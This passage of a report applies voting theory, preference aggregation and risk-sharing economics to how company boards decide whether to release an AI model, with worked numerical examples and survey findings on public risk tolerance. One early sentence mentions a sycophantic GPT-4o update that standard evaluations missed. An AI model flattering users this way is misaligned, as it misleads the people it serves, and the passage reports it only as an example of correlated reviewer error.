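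Suppose 20 out of 1,000 models are bad. If either reviewer can approve a release alone, the company releases on average 3.8 bad models and 970 good ones, for a total value of about 59,000. If both reviewers must approve, it releases on average 0.2 bad models and 794 good ones, for about 77,000. But if only five of the 1,000 were bad, the one-approval rule would do better, with a total value of about 89,000 compared with 80,000.

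These figures assume the reviewers make their errors independently. If they always made the same mistakes, both rules would release 10% of bad models and 90% of good ones, and a second reviewer would make no difference. People who read the same test results can easily make the same mistake. For example, extra reviewers who relied on OpenAI's standard evaluations would probably not have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

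The voting rule may also change how strict reviewers are. Sah and Stiglitz show that when one approval is enough, a reviewer has reason to be stricter, because nobody will recheck a project she accepts and another reviewer may already have rejected it. When everyone must approve, each reviewer can be more lenient, so requiring more approvals no longer guarantees that fewer bad projects get through. At OpenAI, the staff advisers, the chief executive and the safety committee could each be a little less strict because the others might catch a mistake, so three stages of review may give less protection than you would expect from their separate error rates.

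A later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), studies committees in which a fixed number of members must approve a project. Majority rule is best when a project picked at random is worth nothing on average and reviewers are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one. The worse the pool of projects, the more approvals the committee should require.

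The best voting rule also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. Suppose 2% of models are bad and there are five reviewers, each right 90% of the time. After three approvals and two objections, the chance that the model is bad is about 0.23%. That is below the risk-neutral director's tolerance of 0.99%, so she should accept majority rule. If each reviewer is right only 60% of the time, the same vote leaves a 1.3% chance that the model is bad, and she should insist on four approvals.

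Even with the better reviewers, 0.23% is too high for her colleagues with k = 5 and k = 10, who would require four approvals. The directors could agree on how reliable the reviewers are and still disagree about how many must approve.

### When voters have a reason to ignore their own evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a result now called the jury theorem. If each member of a group is independently right more than half the time, a majority of the group is more likely to be right than any one member, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time. The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a safeguard will stop a particular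 attack, and not to how much risk to accept.

Condorcet assumed that people vote according to their own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) argues that voting this way can be a mistake when a jury must be unanimous to convict. The same reasoning applies to a board that must be unanimous to release a model.

Suppose all five directors are risk-neutral and know that 2% of models are bad. Each has privately seen a good or bad sign about this model, and each sign is right 90% of the time. One vote to hold is enough to block release, so a director who has seen a bad sign affects the outcome only if the other four vote to release. If they vote according to their evidence, all four have seen good signs. Four good signs and one bad one put the chance that the model is bad at about 0.003%, so she should vote to release despite the bad sign she saw.

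If all five reasoned like this, they would release every model, and their votes would no longer reveal anything about what each had seen. In the stable outcome for this example, a director who sees a good sign always votes to release, and one who sees a bad sign does so about 39% of the time.

| Rule and behavior | Bad models released | Good models released |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, if everyone votes on her own evidence | 0.001% | 59% |
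| Unanimity, if everyone votes strategically | 1.9% | 73% |
| Majority rule | 0.9% | 99% |

When the five directors vote strategically, they release fewer bad models and more good ones under majority rule than under unanimity. Majority rule also gives them no reason to ignore their own evidence, because a director's vote matters only when the other four are split two to two. The evidence behind those four votes then cancels out, so she has only her own to rely on. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that under unanimity, a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

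*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six, with and without deliberation before the vote. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of a conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that people can vote strategically, but whether unanimity leads to worse group decisions depends on how often they do it. Directors may do it less, because a director who saw a warning sign and still voted for release would have to justify that vote after a disaster.

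Juries also differ from the model in ways that may help unanimity. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added the possibility of a mistrial and, separately, communication among jurors. With either addition, jurors could have good reason to vote honestly under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then avoided mistakes better than any other rule. Boards also talk before they vote, and a divided board can send an AI model back for more testing, somewhat like a mistrial. If the five risk-neutral directors told one another what they had seen, they would all reach the same conclusion, so none would have a reason to lie.

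Directors with different risk tolerances may have a reason to misreport what they saw. Suppose the original five have seen three good signs and two bad ones, which puts the risk at 0.23%. If everyone reports honestly, the board releases the model by three votes to two. The most cautious director doesn't want that, and if she saw one of the good signs, she can say it was bad. Her colleagues will then count two good signs and three bad ones, put the risk at about 15%, and vote to hold. The lie does her no harm in other cases. If four or five of the signs are good, the board will still release the model, and at that lower risk she wants it to.

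Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, note that Coughlan found full honesty impossible in the standard jury model when members might still disagree after sharing everything. They changed the model to allow for how consistent the members' information is, and found that members can often share everything and vote honestly even though they may end up disagreeing. So differences in risk tolerance don't always make directors hide what they know, but a chair can't assume that a frank discussion has brought out all the evidence.

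### Voting on the reasons for a release

A board can also vote on the conditions for a release instead of the release itself. Suppose three directors agree that they should release a model only if harm is unlikely enough and the safeguards will hold.

| | The harm is improbable enough | The safeguards will hold | Release the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | yes | yes |
| Sam | yes | no | no |
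| Tess | no | yes | no |
| Result | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | fails 2–1 |

This is called the discursive dilemma. Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the release that follows from them. The board releases the model if the chair asks about the conditions one at a time, but holds it back if the chair asks only about the release. The dilemma doesn't require a disagreement about the facts, since Tess may have the same risk estimate as the others but a lower tolerance for risk.

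The gap can be much wider with a longer checklist. If five directors each doubt a different item on a list of five, every item passes four to one, yet all five directors oppose the release.

Voting on each condition separately gives a board reasons that fit its decision. If the board votes only on the release, it may have trouble explaining why it held back a model when most directors thought the harm improbable enough and most thought the safeguards would hold. The two methods can be similarly accurate. If each of three directors is independently right about each condition 90% of the time, voting on the conditions releases 94% of the models that meet both, compared with 91% for voting on the release. It also releases 2.7% of the models that meet only one condition, compared with 2.3%.

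Voting on the conditions also gives Sam a reason to misstate his view. He thinks the harm is unlikely enough, but he wants to hold the model because he doubts the safeguards. If he votes no on both conditions, the harm condition fails two to one and the board holds the model.

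## Can different attitudes to risk be combined into one consistent group attitude?

A board that votes separately on each release, or on each condition for a release, can make inconsistent decisions. It could instead try to combine its directors' attitudes into one group attitude and apply that to every model. This works if the directors accept the same probabilities and all maximize expected utility, even if their values differ greatly. It also works if they differ only in risk attitude, as in the five-director example. But if their values differ, and they also disagree about the probabilities or don't maximize expected utility, every known method violates some requirement that seems reasonable.

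### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved the main positive result in 1955. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out what he assumed. Every member of the group maximizes expected utility, using the same probabilities as the others. The group also maximizes expected utility. And the group obeys the Pareto principle, so it prefers an option that everyone prefers, and it is indifferent when everyone is indifferent. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

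group utility = a₁ × U₁ + a₂ × U₂ + … + aₙ × Uₙ + a constant

Here U₁ is the first member's utility, a₁ is the weight the group gives it, and all the weights are positive.

To see why, describe each option by a list of the members' expected utilities. If two options have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list. Now suppose a fair coin decides between two options. Each member's expected utility for the toss is halfway between her utilities for the two options, and the group's is halfway between its own. With other odds, each is an average weighted by those odds. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, has this property. The weights are positive because a group that gave one member zero or negative weight could ignore or oppose her preference when everyone else was indifferent.

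The risk-neutral director puts the loss from a catastrophe at 10,000, and her colleague thinks it would be three times as bad. Both put the probability at 0.5%, so releasing the model is worth +49.5 to her and −50.5 to him. With equal weights, the average is −0.5 and the group narrowly decides to hold the model back. If her weight is twice his, the average is about +16 and the group releases it.

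Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply those weights or a common scale for utilities. A director who multiplied all her utilities by ten would make the same choices as before but have ten times the influence on an unweighted sum. Harsanyi thought he had given utilitarianism a new foundation, but Amartya Sen and others objected that a utility function derived from someone's choices between gambles need not measure how well off that person is. Mongin and Pivato think further assumptions could answer the objection, though each set of assumptions needs its own defense. A board that used Harsanyi's formula would still have to argue about how much each person's values should count, but it could then apply the result consistently.

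### When estimates and values both differ

Board members rarely agree on the probability of a catastrophe. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that combining preferences becomes much harder when members' beliefs differ as well as their values, and Philippe Mongin proved a version closer to Harsanyi's in 1995. If two people differ in both respects, a group that maximizes expected utility with its own probabilities and values can't always respect their unanimous preferences. The group can satisfy a weaker Pareto principle, which applies only when everyone strictly prefers an option, but then it must copy one member's probabilities or values, which is a form of dictatorship.

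The difficulty can arise when directors disagree about probabilities as well as values. Suppose one director, Vera, thinks there is a 5% chance that the safeguards will fail, and another, Will, thinks there is a 0.1% chance. If the group respects their unanimous preferences, its value for any plan has to be a weighted sum of their expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But Vera multiplies the utility of whatever happens after a failure by 0.05, while Will multiplies it by 0.001. With equal weights, Vera's values therefore count fifty times as much as Will's if the safeguards fail, and about the same as his if they hold. The group could then rank the same two results one way after a failure and the other way without one, which a group with a single set of values can't do.

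The difficulty disappears if Vera and Will share either their probabilities or their values. The group then averages whichever they don't share, and Harsanyi's theorem covers the case where they share probabilities. A board whose directors have nearly the same values may also avoid part of the difficulty. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) considers groups that follow the Pareto principle only approximately. When members' values are almost alike, such a group may still have to adopt one member's values, but it no longer has to adopt one member's probabilities.

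### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Vera and Will might vote the same way. Suppose both value a successful release at +100. Vera thinks failure has a 5% chance and values it at −1,000. Will thinks it has only a 0.1% chance but values it at −50,000. Releasing is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = +45 to Vera and 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 50,000 = +49.9 to Will. Both want to release the model, so by the Pareto principle the group should too.

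Now average their beliefs and losses separately. The chance of failure becomes 2.55% and the loss 25,500, and releasing is worth about −553.

Vera accepts the risk because she thinks a failure would be fairly mild, and Will accepts it because he thinks a failure is very unlikely. Each rejects the other's reason. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious and argues that a group has no duty to follow it. In his view, a group needs reasons for its preferences and can get them only from its members, so when the members' reasons conflict, nothing supports their shared conclusion. He describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbor. Some hope the traffic will end the old way of life, while the others expect so little traffic that the old way of life will survive. He thinks an international funder shouldn't treat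 their agreement as a reason to build the bridge.

A board's agreement on its own voting rule could be spurious, resting on incompatible beliefs about how the directors will vote. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which supporters and opponents of a proposal both accept a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of the voters agree with it. Bold and cautious directors could likewise adopt a supermajority rule unanimously, then learn at the first vote that one side had overestimated its support.

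However, the figure of −553 is less reliable than it looks because it averages four calculations, which pair each director's probability with each director's loss.

| | Vera's 5% chance of failure | Will's 0.1% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vera's loss of 1,000 | +45 | +98.9 |
| Will's loss of 50,000 | −2,405 | +49.9 |

The negative average comes entirely from combining Vera's probability with Will's loss, a combination that neither of them believes. If the board used geometric means instead, it would get a probability of about 0.71%, a loss of about 7,071 and a value of about +49, close to what both directors think. Mongin's theorem would still apply, because a group with those averages would overrule both directors on some other choice. But since the result depends on how the board averages, it can't treat −553 as a true value that Vera and Will have missed. The figure is better evidence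 that their agreement is fragile. If they compared their evidence and both settled on a probability of 2.55%, the release would be worth about +72 to Vera and −1,178 to Will, so they would vote differently.

### Whether a group may overrule all its members

In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a narrower Pareto principle, which applies only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the events that determine a choice's results. Mongin's impossibility then no longer applies. The group's values are a weighted sum of the members' values, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Vera and Will disagree about the chance of failure, so their votes don't bind the group. With equal weights, the group would hold the model back.

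Hayashi and Lombardi count unanimity only if each person would prefer the option under every member's beliefs. Will would oppose the release if he accepted Vera's 5%, so the release fails this test as well. The group doesn't have to withhold the model as a result, but it needs another basis for deciding.

One objection to these restrictions is that they let a group do what none of its members wants. *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017) compares two cases. In the first, from Gilboa and colleagues, two gentlemen want to fight a duel. Winning is worth 1 to each and losing −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, the duel has an expected utility of +0.1 for each of them. But one of them will lose, so their utilities will add up to −4, and it seems right to stop them.

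In the second case, a father can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or eight years for whichever of them gets the better grade on their next school test. Each child gives herself a one-in-three chance of getting the better grade. Eight years at those odds is an average of about 2.7 years, so both prefer the certain three. But using the test would give the children eight years in total instead of six, whoever won. If the group counts total years and disregards the children's pessimism, it has to choose the test against both children's wishes, which Ceron and Vergopoulos find as counterintuitive as allowing the duel.

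They call it paternalistic to set aside people's beliefs in this way and suggest a compromise. The group gives weight γ to the members' own expected utilities and the remaining 1 − γ to a calculation with its own probabilities and values. For Vera and Will, the first part is about +47 and the second −553, so the group would release the model only if γ were above roughly 92%. The compromise partly gives up both the Pareto principle and the group's consistency, and somebody still has to choose γ.

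The charge of paternalism is strongest when the members bear the consequences, as the duelists do. Directors who decide for other people have a weaker claim to deference. Someone also has to be in a position to overrule them. If Vera and Will were the whole board, they would release the model unless a separate body, such as OpenAI's safety committee, asked for their reasons and intervened.

Limiting the Pareto principle also doesn't ensure that the group uses its evidence well. Mongin and Pivato give an example that fits a safety review. Suppose a strange test result has three possible explanations, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%, and only the 2% explanation is dangerous. One team rules out the first harmless explanation and another team rules out the second. Each team now puts the dangerous explanation at about 4%, so their average is also 4%. But their findings together prove that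 the dangerous explanation is true, so an outsider who knew both findings should reject the 4% estimate even though the teams agree on it. Averaging works poorly whenever members' estimates rest on different evidence that they haven't shared.

### When members depart from expected utility

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone maximizes expected utility. The coin-toss step in Harsanyi's argument fails for directors who follow Buchak's theory, in which a risk function gives extra weight to worse or better outcomes. At a risk estimate of 0.3%, the director with k = 2 values releasing the model at +39.5 and holding it at 0. She values a fair coin toss between them at about −5, rather than the midpoint of about +20, because the toss halves the chance of the gain and her risk function cuts the weight of that gain to about a quarter. She therefore prefers releasing the model to holding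 it, and prefers either to the coin toss.

The five directors can still combine their attitudes by averaging their risk functions, because they agree on the values of the outcomes and on the probabilities. The averaged function gives each option the average of the values the directors assign to it, so the board never goes against a unanimous preference. The board's risk tolerance is then about 0.27%. At a risk estimate of 0.3%, the average value of releasing is about −11, so the board would withhold a model that the directors would release by a vote of three to two.

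The two methods differ because a vote ignores how strongly each director feels. The most cautious director values that release at −198.9, which outweighs the combined +194 of the three who want it. A board might not want her to have that much influence, and could weight the directors unequally. Any fixed set of weights would still give the board a consistent attitude.

This also stops working when values differ, even if everyone has the same beliefs and the same risk function. The following case adapts an example from *Representation and Aggregation of Preferences under Uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2008). Yara values a public release at 100 and a restricted one at 0, while Zane values them the other way round. Both have k = 2. They can agree on a compromise worth 30 to each, or leave the choice to a regulator who is equally likely to decide either way. Each gives the 50% chance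 of a better result a weight of only 0.25, so leaving it to the regulator is worth 25 to each. Both prefer the compromise, so by the Pareto principle the group should too.

But if the group counts them equally, its average value is 50 for a public release, 50 for a restricted one, and 30 for the compromise. Whatever the regulator decides, the group will get a result it ranks above the compromise. A rule known as statewise dominance therefore implies that the group should leave the choice to the regulator. If Yara and Zane used expected utility, there would be no conflict, because each would value the regulator's decision at 50 and prefer it to the compromise.

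Gajdos and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a wide class of theories about decisions with unknown probabilities. If members' values are diverse enough and the group follows a theory in the same class, a member who is averse to uncertainty, or attracted to it, must either dictate the group's preferences or have no influence on them. This holds even when all members have the same beliefs, so the restriction that Gilboa and colleagues proposed doesn't avoid the problem. Gajdos and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Charles Blackorby, David Donaldson and Mongin, which found combination essentially impossible for rank-dependent utility, the family of theories that includes Buchak's formula.

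The group can avoid this problem by adding up its members' valuations, as Harsanyi's formula does, and giving up dominance reasoning. Yara and Zane's group would then choose the compromise even though it knows that, whatever the regulator decided, it would prefer that decision to the compromise. Alternatively, the group could value each option at the lowest figure any member gives it. This respects unanimity, but Gajdos and colleagues note that it is unclear which other principles of rational choice such a group would satisfy.

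### Whether caution should count when nothing goes wrong

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, found a related conflict between three requirements for judging how well off a single person is. The judgment should respect the person's own preferences between risks and satisfy statewise dominance. It should also ignore risk attitudes when there is no risk, so that a bold and a cautious person with the same income and the same preferences over riskless outcomes count as equally well off.

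No consistent ranking can meet all these demands. Suppose a bold person and a cautious person face the same gamble. However it turns out, they get the same result and are equally well off afterwards. By dominance, they were also equally well off beforehand. The same argument applies to every gamble, so risk attitudes never matter. This contradicts the demand to respect people's preferences when they prefer different gambles because one person is bolder than the other.

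A group that gives up dominance can value each gamble at the certain amount that the person facing it would accept instead. In an example from Fleurbaey and Zuber, a cautious person faces equal chances of an income of 10,000 or 40,000, and would accept 22,500 for certain instead. A risk-neutral person faces equal chances of 9,000 or 37,000, which is worth 23,000 to them. This method ranks the second person as better off, though the first will have more money in either case. A group that plans this way can adopt a policy that it knows it will want to cancel as soon as the uncertainty ends.

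If the group instead gives up respect for people's own risk attitudes, it can judge everyone's prospects by one standard attitude, but it may badly misjudge a risk that a very cautious person would hate. The remaining option is to let risk attitudes affect how well off people are judged to be, even when there is no risk. A cautious person would then count as worse off than a bold one with the same income, as if caution were a burden. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider either option more reasonable than giving up dominance, but they acknowledge that they know of no theory for choosing the standard attitude.

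A board may also want to become more cautious as a group when all its directors become more cautious. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, shows that if the group must also respect unanimous preferences, it has to copy one member's risk preferences for as long as everyone's ranking of riskless outcomes stays the same. He assumes that everyone, including the group, maximizes expected utility, so caution comes from how people value different amounts of a good.

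In Harsanyi's sum of individual utilities, caution about risk also makes the group dislike inequality. Suppose two business partners choose between a sure plan that pays one of them $100,000 and the other nothing, and a gamble with an 80% chance of paying each $49,000 and a 20% chance of paying neither anything. If both value every dollar equally, the sure plan has a total value of 100 and the gamble 78.4, in thousands, so they choose the sure plan. If both are more cautious, and value an income at the square root of its amount in thousands, the sure plan has a total value of 10 and the gamble 11.2. They then choose the gamble, despite being more cautious, because the sure plan is so unequal.

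Hayashi sees two ways to avoid the dictatorship. The group can let risk attitudes affect its choices between certain outcomes, as the partners did, or it can stop treating each person's risk attitude as a matter of taste that the group must respect. His theorem concerns people who care about their own consumption, though it extends to shared outcomes if people also have something private at stake. It therefore matters more to a board whose directors also think about their own shares and careers than to one that judges only the public good.

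### Leaving some questions open

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) divides the usual ways of avoiding the conflict over beliefs into those that weaken the Pareto principle and those that weaken the rationality requirements on the group. For example, the rationality requirements can be weakened to let the group leave some pairs of options unranked. This suits directors who give a range of probabilities because they can't settle on one.

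Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when each member prefers the option under every probability in their own range. The group can then take every member's preferences into account if their ranges overlap. If one director puts a probability at 0.1% to 1% and another puts it at 0.5% to 2%, the group's range must lie between 0.5% and 1%. For members whose ranges don't overlap, Danan and colleagues have a weaker version of the rule that applies only to choices whose possible results everyone values in the same way.

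Overlapping ranges may not be enough if directors find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) lets each member grade probabilities by plausibility. If members' values are diverse enough, the group must ignore someone unless all members agree on at least one probability as the most plausible. Two directors with almost identical ranges would fail this test if one thought 0.6% most plausible and the other 0.7%. Real directors will rarely agree that closely.

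Directors may be unsure of their values too. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) study groups whose members agree on the probabilities but sometimes reserve judgment. Suppose two directors put the chance of catastrophe at 0.45%. One puts the loss at 20,000 and narrowly favors release. The other can't decide whether the loss is 10,000 or 30,000, and so can't decide whether to release. Neither thinks that holding is at least as good as releasing, and Kurata and Nakamura argue that the group shouldn't think so either. The usual Pareto principle doesn't apply here, because only one director has a preference.

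They show that a group follows this principle only if, for every combination of its members' possible values, it keeps at least one set of values that is a weighted sum of those in the combination. With equal weights, the two directors' board would consider losses of both 15,000 and 25,000. The first favors release and the second favors holding, so the board reserves judgment as well. This avoids false precision, but the board must still either release or hold the model, and the outcome then depends on whether it needs agreement to release or agreement to halt. The principle is also harder to satisfy when beliefs are imprecise. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that in most such cases, a group can satisfy it only by taking its values from one member.

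### Sharing out a money risk

Investors have an easier problem, because they can divide a financial risk among themselves. Robert Wilson worked out much of the theory of such groups, called syndicates, in 1968. *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1989) completed it, with examples such as oil companies that drill together. In these syndicates, each member has to consent, everyone agrees on the probabilities, and only money is at stake.

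Economists often describe an investor's attitude to risk with a dollar figure, T. They call it risk tolerance, a term this report has so far used for a maximum probability of harm. The investor's utility from a gain or loss of x dollars is −e^(−x/T), so a larger T means less caution. If every member of a syndicate has a utility function of this form, the best arrangement gives each a share of gains and losses in proportion to their T. The syndicate then behaves like one investor whose T is the sum of the members' values.

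Suppose each investor's figure is $1 million, and a venture has an equal chance of gaining $4 million or losing $2 million. The last column below shows the guaranteed amount an investor would value as much as taking part.

| Arrangement | Result for each investor | Worth to each |
|---|---|---|
| One investor alone | +$4 million or −$2 million | about −$1.31 million |
| Four investors share everything | +$1 million or −$0.5 million | about −$8,000 |
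| Five investors share everything | +$0.8 million or −$0.4 million | about +$30,000 |

No single investor would accept the venture, and neither would four together, but five would, because each then takes a small enough share of the risk. Their individual willingness to take risks hasn't changed.

The result extends to some other utility functions, provided that all the members' functions have the same general shape. Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that a syndicate that doesn't meet this condition would, in almost any financial position, accept some gamble between two ventures even though it would reject either venture alone. The members might prefer different ventures, and the gamble gives each of them a chance at the one they prefer. Even a syndicate that meets the condition has a consistent attitude only to its total winnings, assuming members divide them efficiently. Hayashi points out that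 this doesn't give it a consistent attitude to how the winnings are divided.

An AI company can share some of the risk of a release. Its shareholders split the profits and legal costs, and insurers may take on part of the losses. The company can therefore sensibly accept a financial risk that would be too large for any one of its directors.

People can't divide up a catastrophe that each of them suffers in full. If a model helps to cause a deadly pandemic, or people lose control of it, sharing the risk with others doesn't reduce anyone's exposure. Suppose the five investors still split the $4 million gain, but a failure costs each of them the equivalent of $2 million. Each now has equal chances of gaining $0.8 million and losing $2 million, which is as bad as a certain loss of about $1.37 million. That is worse than taking the original venture alone, and adding more investors would shrink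 each person's gain but not their loss.

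## Do decision-makers accept more risk than the people exposed to it?

Unlike the five investors, who could each refuse to join the venture, most of the people whom an AI release could harm have no say, because a few executives and directors decide for them. These decision-makers may take more risk than outsiders would want, either because people take more risk when choosing for others or because the decision-makers have more to gain and less to lose. Psychologists and economists have found little evidence that people generally take more risk for others, but there are stronger reasons to expect incentives to differ.

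### Choosing for someone else

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies in which 7,576 people chose between safer and riskier options for themselves or for someone else. On average, choices for oneself and for others differed by 0.009 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, found that people took slightly more risk for others on average, but results varied widely between studies.

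These averages combine effects in opposite directions. Batteux and colleagues found that people took about 0.55 standard deviations more risk for others than for themselves in decisions about relationships, such as whether to start a new one, but about 0.27 standard deviations less in medical decisions. They found no overall difference in decisions about money, although people were more cautious for others when all the options were losses.

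According to social values theory, people who choose for others do what they think most people would approve of, which means being bold in romance and cautious in medicine. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) tested this with stories about physical safety, and participants chose more safely for others than for themselves. A release that could kill people resembles those stories, so directors might be more careful with strangers' lives than with their own. But at a company whose staff admire boldness, the theory would predict that directors take more risk for others than for themselves.

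The studies also differ in scale from a release of powerful AI. Nearly all the money experiments used amounts of two or three digits. The medical decisions were hypothetical and mostly concerned a friend or relative. Only five of the 78 effects that Batteux and colleagues analyzed came from people choosing for a group.

*Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* describes an experiment in which participants chose between a guaranteed amount and a chance of a larger one, for themselves and for a friend or a stranger. The choices had real consequences for the recipients. The researchers used them to find the guaranteed amount that each participant valued as much as the gamble. When choosing for strangers, risk-averse people took more risk than they did for themselves, and risk-seeking people took less. Participants showed no such difference when choosing for friends.

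*Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports the same move toward risk neutrality in two experiments. People were less cautious about gains and less reckless about losses when choosing for a stranger than for themselves, probably because they feel less fear and hope about what happens to a stranger. *Economic Decisions for Others* (Mengarelli, Moretti and colleagues, 2014) also reports that 34 people were less loss-averse with a stranger's money than with their own, meaning they gave losses less extra weight relative to gains.

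This could change the five directors' decision because three of them, including the median director, are risk-avoidant. Suppose deciding for strangers moved her halfway to neutrality, from k = 2 to k = 1.5, which would raise her tolerance from 0.50% to about 0.66%. The board would then release a model with an estimated risk of 0.6%, which it would have held back if only the directors were in danger. The size of this shift is a guess, and the experiments on medicine and physical safety suggest a shift in the opposite direction.

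Accountability may counteract this detachment, but Batteux and colleagues found too few studies that varied it to measure its effect. They cite an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk for others than for themselves, but only if they didn't have to answer for their choices. They also cite research in which doctors chose more conservatively for patients than for themselves because they feared legal consequences.

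### Rewards for success without penalties for failure

Executives often have a personal stake in the outcome of their decisions. In 2014 the economists Mathieu Lefebvre and Ferdinand Vieider had subjects in an experiment act as executives and choose how much risk a company should take. They paid some subjects in shares and others in stock options. An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price rises above that level and is worth nothing if the share price ends below it. Subjects paid in options took more risk than was good for the shareholders. Subjects paid in shares also took too much risk, but less than those paid in options.

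A hypothetical example shows why options have this effect. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and will stay there if it holds back a new model. Releasing the model has a 70% chance of raising the price to $130 and a 30% chance of bankrupting the company. If the company releases it, a shareholder loses $9 per share on average. An executive with options to buy at $100 gains $21 per option on average, because each option pays $30 if the release succeeds and she loses nothing if it fails. If she cared only about her options, she would want to release the model if it had any chance of success.

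Ola Andersson and colleagues tested bonus contracts and competition for pay in a large, varied sample. These incentives led people to take more risk on others' behalf, apparently without much concern for those who bore it. Some personality traits weakened this effect.

Shareholders also have limited liability, so they usually can't lose more than their investment. In the earlier arithmetic, a successful release was worth 60 points to the company and its investors and 40 to the public. Suppose the company is worth 1,000 points and a catastrophe causes 10,000 points of damage. The victims can sue, but they can't collect more than the 1,000 points the company has.

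| Whose results count | Gain from success | Loss from catastrophe | Highest acceptable risk, if neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 100 | 10,000 | about 0.99% |
| Owners' only | 60 | 1,000 | about 5.7% |
| Everyone else's | 40 | 9,000 | about 0.44% |

The owners' limit is almost 13 times as high as everyone else's, though both groups have the same attitude to risk. At a 2% chance of catastrophe, the release is worth about +39 to the owners and −141 to everyone else. The owners also have no financial reason to make the worst disasters less severe, because the company goes bankrupt whether the damage is 1,000 or 10,000.

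Shareholders who own many companies may tolerate even more risk at any one of them. A pension fund with 1% of its money in an AI company would lose only that 1% if the company failed, so it has less reason to be cautious than a founder whose fortune is mostly in the company. But this applies only to losses that stay within the company. If an AI-enabled attack shut down banks and power grids, the fund's other investments would fall too, and it could lose more than an investor who owned only AI shares.

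The table leaves out some reasons directors have to be careful. A company with a reputation for dangerous products can lose customers and staff, and the executives responsible may struggle to find another job. Regulators can fine a company or restrict its products before anyone sues. At OpenAI, the Delaware terms also forbid directors from considering shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions.

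A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill executives and their families too, and limited liability would not protect them. But a cyberattack on hospitals in another country might not affect them personally. The gap in incentives is therefore probably widest for harms that are too large for the company to pay for but still fall mainly on other people.

However, insiders who fear a shared disaster have kept building AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, has put the risk from AI as high as 20%. They may continue because they believe that others would build the technology anyway and that their own involvement makes it safer, so their work doesn't prove that they find those odds acceptable.

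### What the public says it would accept

Most polls ask how worried people are about AI, but a 2025 survey of 933 Australians came closer to measuring their risk tolerance by offering explicit trades. Noetel, who helped run the survey, reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) that half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

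Half of the sample was far more cautious than self-interest alone would suggest. Someone with 40 years left to live who could gain 20 more would break even on expected years of life at a one-in-three chance of immediate death. People who refuse a 1% risk may care about future generations, or want to protect others who haven't agreed to the risk. They may also doubt that AI would deliver the benefits. Noetel's article describes the trade but doesn't reproduce the question, and "catastrophic" could mean anything from a deadly attack to human extinction.

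The comparison in Noetel's headline is less useful than the survey itself. Each flight carries a 1-in-30-million risk of death, while the lowest forecast Noetel cites is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Someone who took one flight a year until then would face a total risk of about 1 in 400,000, which makes the AI figure 8,000 times as high. With 20 flights a year, it would be 400 times as high. Not every catastrophe would kill everyone, so a 2% chance of one also isn't a 2% chance of death for each person.

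American polls from the fall of 2026 suggest that the public wants a more cautious approach to AI development. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

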